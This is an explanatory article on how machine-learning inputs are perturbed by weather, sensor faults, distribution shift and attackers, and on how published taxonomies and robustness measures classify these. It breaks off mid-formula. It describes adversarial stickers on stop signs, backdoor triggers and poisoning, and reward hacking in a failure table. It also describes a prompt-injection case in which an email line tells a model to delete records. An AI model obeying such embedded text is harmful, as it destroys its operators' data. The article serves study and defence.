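# Intentional and Unintentional Perturbations of Machine-Learning Inputs and Their Threat Models

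## What an input perturbation is and what a threat model specifies

An input perturbation is a change to the input of a trained machine-learning model that leaves the correct answer the same. For example, thin fog may stop a program from recognising a stop sign in camera pictures, although a person can still read the sign correctly. Paint put on the sign to fool the program is also a perturbation. Engineers have to plan for both. They can use weather records to estimate roughly how much fog a road will get, but they have nothing comparable for a person who wants the program to fail, because what that person does depends on what they know about the program and what they can reach. A threat model sets out the assumptions engineers make about perturbations: who or what may change the input, with what aim, with what knowledge of the model, and within what limits.

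### How a classifier turns a picture into a label

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, called labels. The input is a list of numbers. For a colour picture, these are the red, green and blue brightness values of each pixel, so a picture 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high is a list of 3,072 numbers. The model uses these numbers to compute a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score.

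Instead of writing the rule for the scores by hand, developers collect pictures that people have labelled and run a training program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels. They then test the model on labelled pictures kept out of training. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) point out in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, that the error rate in this test is a good estimate of the error rate in use only if the pictures in use resemble the ones the developers collected. Pictures taken on a real road often differ from those in the collection.

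Requiring the correct answer to stay the same excludes some changes. If the fog is so thick that nobody could read the sign, the picture no longer has a right answer, and a wrong label is hardly a failure of the model. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar point that someone who wants self-driving cars to crash can put a bag over the stop sign or knock it down without knowing anything about machine learning. A better classifier wouldn't solve that problem, so the car needs another way to handle a junction where the sign is missing. It would need one even without vandals, because signs also blow over in the wind.

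Attacks also differ in when they happen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates attacks at the training stage from attacks on a model already in use. Adding mislabelled pictures to the training data is a poisoning attack, which corrupts the model itself. Altering only the input to a trained model is an evasion attack. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first uses doctored training pictures to make the model err whenever a certain pattern appears, such as a white square, and later puts that pattern into the input. An input perturbation happens after training, so the term excludes poisoning.

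### Five troubles for one camera

Several things can change how a stop sign appears to a car that reads road signs with a camera. Fog can obscure the sign. A failing sensor can drop columns of pixels, which leaves black stripes down every picture. In another country, the sign may have a design that was absent from the training pictures. A teenager may put a sticker on the sign as a joke. Someone who wants cars to drive through the junction without stopping may add a few marks, having worked out which ones make the model read the stop sign as a speed limit.

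NIST describes an attack in which researchers evaded a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs.

Fog is a corruption, a degradation that arises without regard to the model. The black stripes come from a sensor fault, a defect in the measuring device or its data link. The foreign sign is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model meets in training and those it meets in use. Nothing has altered the sign or its image, but the case belongs with the others because the right answer is still "stop" and the model may still miss it. The joke sticker is harder to classify because a person put it there on purpose but without thinking of the model, so any error it causes is an accident.

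An image alone may not show what caused a perturbation. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) note in *Machine Learning Robustness* that a patch of white pixels on a traffic sign can mimic snow. A white sticker would look much the same, whoever put it there and for whatever reason. Telling these cases apart requires information about the source of the change, which belongs in the threat model.

### The parts of a threat model

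Security researchers usually write threat models about people. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) treats "threat model" and "attacker model" as the same thing, a description of an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. By that definition, four of the camera's five problems have no threat model. Risk assessment outside machine learning covers more than attackers. NIST's security glossary defines *threat source* to include both deliberate exploitation of a weakness and situations that may trigger one by accident. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) lists hostile attacks alongside human error, equipment failure, and disasters or accidents beyond an organisation's control. According to the guide, several sources can produce the same event: a server may go offline because of an attack, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power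 cut.

Under this broader interpretation, a threat model for the road-sign camera has four parts, which we can try to specify for each problem the camera faces.

| Trouble | Source | Aim | Knowledge of the model | Changes to allow for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Weather | None | None | Fog densities on the car's routes, and how often each occurs |
| Dropped pixel columns | A defect in the camera | None | None | The sensor's usual defects, and their rates |
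| Foreign sign design | A new place of use | None | None | Sign designs in the countries where people drive the car |
| Joke sticker | A passer-by | Amusement | None | Whatever people tend to stick on signs |
| Chosen marks | An attacker | A stop sign read as something else | Anything from none to complete | Any marks within a stated limit |

When the source is nature, the columns for aim and knowledge are empty, because fog has no goal and does not depend on which model the car runs. For an attacker, the last column holds a limit, and we assume the attacker will use the worst change within it. For weather, it holds a probability distribution over conditions. The NIST guide similarly bases the likelihood of an adversarial threat on intent, capability and choice of target, and the likelihood of other threats on historical evidence and other data. It also describes threat shifting, in which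 adversaries change their plans in response to safeguards. Only adversaries do this: an attacker whose marks stop working can look for new ones, while fog does not change when engineers fit the car with a model that copes with it.

Among the parts of a threat model that apply only to attackers, the attacker's knowledge most clearly separates a chosen change from a random one. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and use to train a new model. A vandal who pastes the same printed pattern on every sign in town without checking its effect therefore poses a problem of the same mathematical form as the teenager's sticker, even though the vandal is malicious. The form changes if the attacker examines the model or its outputs before choosing what to alter.

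A clearly stated threat model can still be unrealistic. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* describes a hypothetical attacker who may have no bearing on real attackers, and treats realism as a separate question. Gilmer and colleagues question the realism of much of the research of the time. Nearly every defence paper they surveyed assumed an attacker who receives a randomly drawn picture and may change it only slightly, but they could find no real product for which an attacker would need the change to be undetectable. For example, someone attacking a stop sign can deface it conspicuously.

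### The error set and two measures of robustness

Whatever its source, a perturbation does damage only when it gives the model a picture that the model labels wrongly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define the error set, E, as all inputs on which a given classifier is wrong. E depends on the model, so retraining changes it but weather does not. They consider only altered versions of real pictures and assume that the alteration does not change the correct label.

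Two distributions are needed as well. Write p for the distribution of clean pictures, the kind the model trained on, and q for a corrupted distribution: take a picture from p and apply a random corruption to it, such as noise or a random density of fog. Corruption robustness is then

P[x ∉ E], for x drawn from q,

the probability that the model is right on a randomly corrupted picture. Adversarial robustness is

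P[d(x, E) > ε], for x drawn from p.

Here d(x, E) is the distance, under a chosen measure, from the clean picture x to the nearest picture in the error set, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the threat model allows. The formula gives the share of clean pictures that have no error within distance ε. A clean picture that the model gets wrong is itself in E, at distance zero, so it counts as a failure even without an attack. Adversarial robustness therefore can't exceed accuracy on clean pictures.

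A model's error rate on random corruptions does not determine whether an attacker can find an error close to the clean input. In a two-dimensional sketch, let a dot represent a clean picture and the disc within 10 millimetres of it represent altered versions, with a random corruption equally likely to land anywhere in the disc. Suppose the error set, the points where the model is wrong, is a wedge 3.6 degrees wide that runs inward from the edge of the disc and stops 1 millimetre short of the dot. The wedge covers about 1% of the disc, so the model is right on 99% of random corruptions, but an attacker with a budget of 2 millimetres can still cause an error by choosing a point near the wedge's tip. If the error set is instead the right half of the ring between 6 and 10 millimetres from the dot, it covers 32% of the disc. The model is then wrong on roughly one in three random corruptions, but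 the same attacker cannot reach any of the errors.

Corruption robustness depends on how much of the neighbourhood around an input the model gets wrong, and adversarial robustness depends on how close the nearest error is. The two are more closely linked for real images, which have thousands of dimensions, than in a two-dimensional drawing. Ford and colleagues show that in such high-dimensional spaces, even a small error rate under random noise tends to come with an error very close to the original image.

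Each measure also depends on a choice that the evaluator must justify. For corruption robustness, that choice is q. A model's score in light fog is weak evidence of how it will do in dense fog, and weaker evidence of how it will do with dropped columns. For adversarial robustness, the choice is ε together with the measure of distance. Gilmer and colleagues give an example of how poorly this choice can match human sight. A person will hardly notice if a whole picture shifts sideways by one pixel, but the usual measures compare pictures pixel by pixel, so for most pictures they give a large distance between the shifted version and the original.

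The second formula involves no adversary. It describes where the errors are, whether or not anybody looks for them. Ford and colleagues nevertheless call any error within the budget an "adversarial example". A year earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had reserved the term for inputs that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and had stressed that the attacker matters rather than any special property of the input. Justin Gilmer co-wrote both papers, so the two usages don't belong to opposing groups of researchers. The narrower usage makes clear where the change to the input came from.

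### Robustness of what, and to what

Because both measures leave a choice open, calling a model "robust" without further detail conveys almost nothing. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) start from the common intuition that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output. They show that this leaves open which changes count, which output matters, and how stable it must be. They reduce these questions to two things that anyone claiming robustness has to state: robustness of what, meaning the performance that must hold, and robustness to what, meaning the changes it must withstand. They also quote a technical report on neural networks, adopted as a European standard, that describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No road-sign camera could meet that description, because a bag could block its view.

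Their account draws on Freiesleben and Grote, whose definition has four places to fill. There is a target, the thing that should stay stable, and a modifier, the thing that changes. There is a domain, the range of changes under consideration, and a tolerance, the amount by which the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D, with tolerance α, if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

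where do(M = m) means that one sets the modifier to the value m and d measures how far the target then moves. For the camera one might write: the share of stop signs that the model recognises (target) falls by no more than two percentage points (tolerance) when fog (modifier) cuts visibility to anything down to 100 metres (domain). An engineer can test that claim, and it may turn out false. It also carries no promise about stickers.

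The right tolerance depends on how harmful an error would be. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less change in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Which changes are relevant also depends on the application. Attacks matter a great deal for self-driving cars and perhaps not at all for an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. Recent definitions explicitly limit robustness to particular changes. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) defines it as reliable predictive performance "under specified changes" in the input.

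The "of what" half can decide whether a model counts as robust, though people tend to take it for granted. Tamponi and colleagues stress that measures of performance are not interchangeable. Recall is the share of real stop signs that the model reports, and precision is the share of its reported stop signs that are real. If the model reports nothing when it cannot make out a sign, fog could halve its recall without changing its precision. The model would then count as robust to fog when measured by precision, even though a car relying on it could miss stop signs and drive through junctions.

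Even when robustness is measured only by accuracy, the way the score is calculated can change which model ranks higher. One score that Ben Braiek and Khomh present divides a model's accuracy on altered inputs by its accuracy on clean ones, so a value near one counts as robust. A hypothetical model that reads 95% of signs correctly in clear air and 85% in fog scores 0.89, while a second that reads 60% in clear air and 57% in fog scores 0.95. The second counts as more robust because it loses a smaller share of its accuracy. Under Ford and colleagues' definition of corruption robustness, with q as the distribution of foggy pictures, the first model is more robust, at 85% against 57%, and it is the one a driver in fog would want.

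## How published taxonomies divide perturbations by intent

Specifying which input changes a model must withstand requires a list of the changes that can happen. Researchers have published several such lists, or taxonomies, and many of them first divide changes by whether somebody wanted the model to fail. This easily separates fog from marks chosen by an attacker. A sticker placed as a joke is harder to classify, and the taxonomies differ on where such cases belong.

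### The 2019 list of failure modes

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) lists both attacks and accidents, where other taxonomies had covered one or the other. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, from Microsoft and Harvard, wrote it for software developers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers, who lacked common words for the ways machine learning goes wrong. They revised the list after testing it with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners.

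"Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems" defines an intentional failure as one "caused by an active adversary attempting to subvert the system", whether to get a wrong answer, infer private training data or steal the model. In an unintentional failure, the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The paper lists eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones. Only some of them involve the input to a model already in use.

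| Failure | What happens | Involves the input in use? |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | | |
| Perturbation attack | An attacker alters an input to get the answer they want | Yes |
| Poisoning attack | An attacker contaminates the training | No |
| Model inversion | An attacker recovers private features through careful queries | Only to extract information |
| Membership inference | An attacker finds out whether a record was in the training data | Only to extract information |
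| Model stealing | An attacker rebuilds the model from its answers | Only to extract information |
| Reprogramming | An attacker crafts an input that makes the model do a different task | Yes |
| Physical adversarial example | An attacker makes an object that misleads the model | Yes |
| Malicious provider | A supplier recovers a customer's training data | No |
| Supply-chain attack | An attacker tampers with a model that others download | No |
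| Backdoor | A supplier trains a model to fail when a secret trigger appears | Yes, through the trigger |
| Software exploit | An attacker uses an ordinary bug in supporting software | Sometimes |
| **Unintended** | | |
| Reward hacking | A system earns its stated reward in a way nobody wanted | No |
| Side effects | A system damages its surroundings while pursuing its goal | No |
| Distributional shift | A system cannot adapt to a new environment | Yes |
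| Natural adversarial example | A model fails on an input that nobody altered | Yes |
| Common corruption | A model fails on tilted, zoomed or noisy images | Yes |
| Incomplete testing | Developers did not test under realistic conditions | Sometimes |

One published taxonomy gives the example of a perturbation attack in which noise added to an X-ray image changes the model's answer from normal to abnormal. Its example of distributional shift is two game-playing programs that had learned to avoid lava in a simulation. When researchers moved the lava slightly, the programs no longer avoided it.

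Siva Kumar and colleagues add three fields for the attacks alone. The first records whether the attacker needs some knowledge of the model or can work by sending queries and observing the answers. The second records whether the attack compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability. The third records whether the attacker breaks the usual technical rules of access. In seven of the eleven attacks, including the perturbation attack and the physical adversarial example, the attacker does not break them. The attacker prepares the altered image offline and submits it as any customer would, so a log of sign-ins and permissions would show nothing wrong.

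The integrity label fits perturbation attacks poorly. Under the definition given, integrity means that only authorised parties can modify the system, but someone who alters a picture corrupts the system's answer without modifying the system itself.

The unintended failures get much less detail. All six have the same entry under "compromises", the safety of the system, and there is no field for how often a condition occurs or how severe it gets, which is what an engineer would most want to know about fog. The definition also fits some of the six poorly. "Formally correct" describes reward hacking well, since the program does earn a high score under the rule its designers wrote, but it doesn't in any sense describe a camera that reads a foggy stop sign as a speed limit. In practice the group holds whatever goes wrong without an adversary, and its entries overlap. A team that never tested in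 fog could file the same crash under common corruption, because of the fog, or under incomplete testing, because of the team's omission.

### Faults, malice and deliberate mistakes

Engineers who study computer failures in general had already described intent more finely. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) classify the faults of systems ranging from single logic gates to networks with human operators. They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so someone has to judge or guess what the fault was.

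The taxonomy classifies each fault from eight viewpoints, each with two main values. These are the phase in which the fault arose (development or use), its location (inside or outside the system), its cause (natural or human), what it affects (hardware or software), the objective (malicious or not), the intent (deliberate or not), the competence involved (accident or incompetence), and its persistence (lasting or temporary). This gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but many make no sense because a natural fault has no objective, intent or competence. The taxonomy identifies 31 likely combinations.

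The taxonomy classifies malice and deliberateness separately. A malicious fault comes from someone who wants to harm the system while it is in use. Nonmalicious faults are either mistakes, where people do something without being aware of it, or bad decisions, where they act deliberately but don't foresee the damage. For example, an operator who knowingly breaks a procedure without realising what may follow has committed a deliberate, nonmalicious fault. The taxonomy doesn't divide malicious faults this way, because the aim of causing harm already makes them deliberate.

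The joke sticker plausibly counts as deliberate and nonmalicious, because the teenager meant to put it up but did not foresee that a car would misread the sign. However, Avizienis and colleagues wrote their definitions with developers and operators in mind rather than passers-by. They also list vandals as an example of intruders, malicious entities who try to exceed their authority and alter or halt a service. The police might call the sticker vandalism, but a teenager who has never thought about cars that read signs is hardly trying to alter their service.

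Fog is hard to place in this scheme. Natural faults are physical faults in hardware, from causes such as radiation, wear or a noisy input line, but fog leaves the camera working correctly and recording a grey scene. In the scheme, an external fault usually needs an existing internal fault, called a vulnerability, to do harm. The scheme compares an attempted intrusion with a physical disturbance that "exploits" a lack of shielding. By the same reasoning, fog and an attacker's marks may both exploit the same weakness in the road-sign model, its error set.

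In the foreign sign example, the scheme places the fault with the engineers. Under the scheme, a specification can itself contain a fault, for instance when its writers don't fully describe where the system will operate. If the engineers forgot that people would drive the car abroad, the fault is theirs and dates from development. If they knew and chose to save money on foreign training pictures, the fault is still theirs, but it is deliberate.

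### Schemes that classify only attacks

Machine-learning security researchers have often left accidents out of their taxonomies. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes attacks on a learning system along three axes. Its example is an intrusion detector, a program that labels network traffic as normal or as an intrusion.

Influence is the attacker's control over training. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the model or analyses it offline. Only exploratory attacks concern the input to a trained model. The security violation is one of integrity if intrusions pass as normal, and of availability if the detector produces so many false positives and false negatives that it becomes unusable. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which focus on one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate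 attacks, which succeed if the detector misses any intrusion.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) kept the axes and added privacy violations, in which an attacker uses a model's responses to infer confidential information. They also classified two common spammer tricks as exploratory integrity attacks: disguising the words that give a message away and padding the message with innocent ones.

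The chosen marks on the stop sign belong in the same category, because the attacker wants the model to miss a sign that matters. They are targeted if the attacker cares about one junction and indiscriminate if any stop sign will do. Later writers use "targeted" differently, which can mislead readers who compare old and new papers. In Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues' *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a targeted attack aims at a particular wrong label. A pattern that makes the model read every stop sign as a speed limit sign would be indiscriminate in the 2006 sense and targeted in the newer one.

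The other four problems don't fit on the axes because they involve no attacker. But weather can cause both harms that Barreno and colleagues describe. Fog can make the camera miss stop signs, and snow could set off so many false alarms that drivers switch the system off.

### The split into adversarial and natural robustness

Much robustness research uses a simpler division. Tocchetti and colleagues, who summarised 380 papers, found two main branches, robustness to adversarial perturbations and robustness to natural ones. They describe adversarial perturbations as imperceptible, non-random changes that maximise the model's error, and natural perturbations as common forms of noise and degradation. The joke sticker fits neither description, because anyone can see it, the teenager did not choose it to maximise an error, and it did not arise naturally.

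Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) define non-adversarial changes as all those without malicious intent behind them, whether natural or artificial. Every case now fits a category, but the non-adversarial one mixes fog, image compression, gradual drift and changes that teenagers make without malice.

Under the 2026 definition, distribution shift can also be either intentional or unintentional, because an attacker can induce it just as a change of season can. The 2019 list instead classes distributional shift as an unintended failure. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018), a survey of attacks and defences, is closer to the 2026 definition, since it includes robustness to drift in the inputs among the goals of defence.

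Mathematical treatments often leave intent out of their definitions. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) opens with a malicious adversary, but its formal threat model consists only of a measure of size and a perturbation budget. Any change within the budget counts, whether random noise produced it or an attacker calculated it. The paper also uses "corruptions" for the attacker's changes, a word that many other authors reserve for fog and blur. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines an adversarial example using a classifier, an input with its true label, a way to measure size and a radius. This definition doesn't mention an attacker, so it follows the wider of the term's two usages.

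### Where the schemes put the five road-sign troubles

| Trouble | Failure modes (2019) | Fault classes (2004) | Attack axes (2006) | Split by malice (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Common corruption | Natural, but not a hardware fault | No place | Non-adversarial |
| Dropped pixel columns | Closest to common corruption | Natural hardware fault | No place | Non-adversarial |
| Foreign sign design | Distributional shift | Developers' omission or decision | No place | Non-adversarial |
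| Joke sticker | At most, incomplete testing | Deliberate, nonmalicious | No place | Non-adversarial |
| Chosen marks | Physical adversarial example | Malicious, external | Exploratory, integrity | Adversarial |

The chosen marks count as an attack under all four schemes. The most useful difference between the schemes is in how they classify the foreign sign. Someone who classifies that failure as distributional shift will probably look for a model that adapts better to new places. Classifying it as a developers' omission identifies people who could have prevented it, and leads to the question of why nobody wrote down the countries where people would drive the car. The fix may then be to collect pictures or to restrict where the system operates.

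How to classify the dropped columns depends on where the system's boundary lies. A worn sensor is an internal fault for the team that builds the whole car, but for a company that supplies only the classifier, it is part of the outside world, like fog.

### Cases that straddle the line

Suppose a researcher runs a model on a million ordinary photographs and keeps only the 20,000 it mislabels. Siva Kumar and colleagues call such pictures natural adversarial examples and the search for them hard negative mining. The model is 98% accurate on the original million but, by construction, 0% accurate on the new collection. The collection is useful for studying the model's weaknesses, but its error rate doesn't measure how often users will encounter them.

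The taxonomy classes these pictures as unintended because no attacker altered them. Yet its description of the failure includes confusing a system by passing it such a picture, and a person who does that has an aim. Tocchetti and colleagues mention a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A driver may come across that scene by chance, a tester may find it in a video archive, and an attacker could take it from the same archive and show it to the car on a screen. The picture can be the same in all three cases. Only the third is an evasion attack, and "adversarial example" is a misleading name for the other two.

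An attacker may not even need an archive. Imagine a fraudster who stages collisions for the insurance money and wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign. Say fog covers the junction 2% of the time, and the model misses the sign on 15% of approaches in fog and 1% in clear air. Over all conditions, the miss rate is

0.02 × 0.15 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0128,

or about 1.3%. The fraudster simply waits for fog and faces a car that fails 15% of the time, nearly twelve times as often. Nobody has changed a pixel, so this is not a perturbation attack as the 2019 list defines one, where the attacker modifies the query. Nor does the 2004 scheme have a single class for it, because the fog is natural and the malice belongs to the person who waits. The attack axes cope best. An exploratory attacker may look for an input that the model already gets wrong, and Huang and colleagues explicitly allow for attackers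 who discover false negatives as well as those who create them.

Vandalism is the reverse case. A person who sprays paint over a sign to annoy the town council is malicious towards the council but has no interest in the model. Definitions that require an intent to subvert the machine-learning system exclude this person, while a looser reading of "malicious intent" includes them. A taxonomy based on malice therefore has to specify the target of the malice, and few do so clearly.

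Some people manipulate a model without wishing anyone harm. For example, if a lender approves loans for applicants who score at least 600, some applicants may rearrange their accounts to raise their score. If each extra point costs them £4 in time and fees and approval is worth £100 to them, only those scoring from 575 to 599 have reason to do this. Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied this behaviour under the name strategic classification. Whether it is an input perturbation depends on what the applicant does. Paying off a debt may make the applicant a safer borrower, which would change the correct answer, whereas moving money between accounts before the check changes the input but not the correct answer.

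The lender might respond by raising the cutoff to 625. An honest applicant with a score of 610, who would have qualified before, would then have to spend £60 on the same tricks.

Whether these applicants are attackers depends on the definition. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page, counts learning how to manipulate inputs "in order to obtain a preferred outcome" as part of adversarial machine learning, which covers both the applicant and the fraudster. The 2019 definition is narrower because it requires an adversary who tries to subvert the system, and people may reasonably disagree about whether moving money between accounts is subversion. The access field doesn't help to decide, because perturbation attackers and honest customers submit their inputs in the same way.

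A perturbation that counts as an attack on a model can also protect someone's privacy. The physical attacks in the 2019 list include glasses with a printed design that stops a face-recognition system from recognising the wearer correctly. A fugitive might wear them, and so might someone at a lawful demonstration who does not want to end up in a database. For the model's operator both are evasion attacks, and their mathematical description is the same. But the demonstrator could fairly say that the surveillance is the intrusion. By the standard of Avizienis and colleagues, an intruder tries to exceed their authority, and a person who covers their own face where that is legal does not. Calling the wearer an "adversary" adopts the operator's point of view by default. Siva Kumar and colleagues seem aware of this, since they ask lawyers who use their categories to consider where civil liberties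 are at stake.

An accidental input to a language model can be identical to an attack. Suppose a company uses a model to sort customer emails, and a customer pastes in a line from an old manual that says "delete all earlier entries before you begin." If the model takes this as an instruction and deletes the company's records, the customer has done nothing wrong and altered nothing. If a saboteur had planted the same words, security staff would call it prompt injection. None of the six unintended failures in the 2019 list covers text that a model mistakes for a command. The closest is the natural adversarial example.

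The 2004 scheme does better on this case because it separates the outside event from the weakness that lets it do harm. The weakness is that the model receives data and instructions in the same stream of text, and it exists whoever wrote the email. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still draws on that scheme, taking its defence goals from the security attributes in Avizienis and colleagues, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. The lost records would breach those goals in either case.

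### Whether intent should come first

Security teams have the most practical reasons to ask about intent early. Siva Kumar and colleagues noticed that developers and lawyers tended to think of every machine-learning failure as a familiar software attack, such as data theft, so a separate vocabulary was needed. They report that Microsoft used their taxonomy to change its development process across the company. Engineers who build machine-learning systems now had a threat model to work through before release, and incident responders had a standard way to classify what they found.

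Some countermeasures make sense only against a person. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance based on the taxonomy, recommends a minimum delay between calls to a model, because an attacker often has to try many versions of an input before one works. This delay does not help when fog obscures a camera's view. The guidance's severity ratings also depend on how much control the attacker gains. Forcing the model to give a chosen wrong label is rated "critical", while causing any wrong label is rated "important", one grade lower.

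Another reason to divide perturbations by intent, which courts and regulators share, is to assign responsibility, since a person who tampers with a sign and a company that never tested in fog are responsible for different things. Avizienis and colleagues added incompetence to their scheme so that very bad decisions by unqualified people would not be classed as accidents. They expected that a board of inquiry or a court might be needed to distinguish incompetence from accident.

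The main objection to dividing failures by intent is that intent is often the last thing anyone learns about a failure, and sometimes nobody learns it. Marshall and colleagues describe attackers who probe offline and leave no visible trace in the traffic to the model. They also warn of floods of false alerts that administrators cannot tell from real ones. One attack variant in their guidance generally consists of injecting random noise, and the resulting image may look no different from the output of a faulty sensor. A responder who must first classify a failure as intentional or unintentional will have to guess, and a wrong guess sends the case to the wrong team.

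Another objection is that intent may not determine whether a failure is a security problem. *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, makes this argument about a NIST draft that has since been replaced, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019). Its example is a model that counts the people in a video and tends to overlook anyone in a winter hat. At a locked door, where the model checks that only one person enters per badge, the hat is a security risk because someone could wear one to slip in behind an employee. In a pharmacy that counts its queue to plan staffing, the hat only makes the count less accurate. This is true even if an adversary designs the hat to fool the model, because the pharmacy's security policy covers customers' identities and the count data, but not the count's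 accuracy.

The test in this argument is whether an outcome breaks the system's security policy, and vulnerability handlers use a similar test. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) adopts the CERT Coordination Center's definition of a vulnerability as a set of conditions that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", whether or not anyone intends the violation. SEI would still define an "attack" as an intentional act, so its proposal separates the act from the outcome.

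*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes partway in this direction. It argues that existing schemes often cover only the model or its pipeline, and proposes judging attacks by whether they defeat the system's operational objective. The car's objective is to stop at the junction, so a misread sign matters little if the car stops anyway because of its map. This is better than counting wrong labels, but the definition still requires adversarial influence, so it excludes a car that runs the same junction because of fog.

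Knowing that a perturbation violates a policy doesn't tell engineers how to test a repair. If the policy is that the car stops at every stop sign, then fog, a joke sticker and deliberately chosen marks all lead to the same violation. But a repair for fog needs testing on a sample of foggy pictures, while a repair for chosen marks needs a search for the worst pattern. Malice doesn't reliably indicate which test a case needs. The demonstrator in printed glasses means no harm, but the glasses use a design that somebody developed to fool such models, so this case also calls for a search.

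Planning and incident response therefore need to start with different questions. Before release, a team can go through possible sources of perturbation one by one, and it makes sense to separate people from weather first, because only people have aims and knowledge to consider. After a crash, the team knows that the car failed to stop and has the camera image. It can record both that day, start looking for the model's weakness, and leave the intent field blank until somebody finds out who marked the sign.

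## Natural noise and sensor faults

When a car's camera photographs a stop sign, light from the sign passes through air, glass and a colour filter before reaching a silicon chip. Several programs then process the chip's signal before the model receives it as a list of numbers. Any of these can change the numbers without anyone intending it. It is fairly easy to find out what such changes look like, but much harder to find out how often they happen.

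### From the scene to the model

Weather and light affect the scene before the camera captures it. Fog lowers contrast and hides detail, and a low sun can cover half the scene in glare. The lens may also be out of focus, scratched, dirty, or covered in raindrops or ice. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists 26 such failures for a vehicle camera. It uses failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method for identifying how each part can fail and how that failure affects the output.

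The sensor chip behind the lens is a grid of tiny receptors that measure brightness but not colour. A dead receptor leaves a black dot. A mosaic of red, green and blue filters covers the grid, so each receptor measures the brightness of one colour. The camera's image processor estimates the two missing colours at every point from the neighbouring receptors, reduces noise, sharpens edges and corrects for the lens. One correction removes chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that appear because glass bends some colours more than others. If the processor skips that step, the picture has purple edges but is still easy for a person to read.

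Compression and transmission also damage data. JPEG compression discards detail and leaves visible artefacts, and single-bit errors can scatter wrongly coloured pixels over an image. Pre-processing software can also introduce errors. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, mention out-of-range sensor readings that a system stores as a special code and later decodes as an extreme value. The model then receives a spike that never happened, even though the sensor worked as designed.

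*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) separates failures of sensor hardware from changes in weather and light. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts natural disturbances into environmental, sensor and object noise. Ice on a lens is hard to place in either scheme because it comes from the weather but stays on the device. The distinction between sensor and environment matters more for repairs than for the model, because a driver can scrape ice off a lens but can't remove fog.

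### Noise that is always there and faults that begin

Every picture contains shot noise, which no repair can remove because it comes from light arriving as separate photons. The number of photons a pixel collects varies from one exposure to the next, typically by about the square root of the average. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average will typically be off by about 100, or 1%. At dusk, when it collects only 100, the typical deviation is 10, or 10%.

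A sensor fault lasts until someone fixes it or its cause goes away. Averaging many readings reduces noise that varies independently from one reading to the next, but it does not remove the error from a lasting fault. Suppose a thermometer has random noise of 0.5 °C and a calibration fault that makes it read 1 °C too high. The average of 100 independent readings has a random error of only 0.05 °C, but it still includes the 1 °C calibration error.

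The same applies to a model that processes many frames. If fresh noise makes it miss a stop sign in 10% of frames, independently, it will miss the sign in ten consecutive frames about once in ten billion tries. If dead pixel columns cover the sign's lettering while the car is standing still, the model may miss the sign in all ten. An error rate measured on separate pictures does not show whether misses will repeat across frames.

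The effect of a disturbance can also depend on whether it is present from the start or begins partway through a task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm, and applies similar changes in both ways. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in only 6.3% of runs when the camera was in an unfamiliar position from the start, but in 60.8% when the camera changed during the run. The pattern reversed when the change was to the scene. The policy succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the target container was in an unfamiliar place from the start, but in 29.2% when the container moved while the arm was working. A late camera change may do less harm because part of the task is already done, while a container that moves late makes the robot's existing plan wrong.

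### ImageNet-C and the standard form of the test

Engineers can't wait for every kind of weather, so they usually simulate it. The common method comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. The tester picks a type of corruption and a severity, which together fix a probability distribution over changes. A program draws a change from that distribution and applies it to a labelled picture, and the label stays as it was. The quantity that Hendrycks and Dietterich want to estimate is

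E over c from C of P[f(c(x)) = y],

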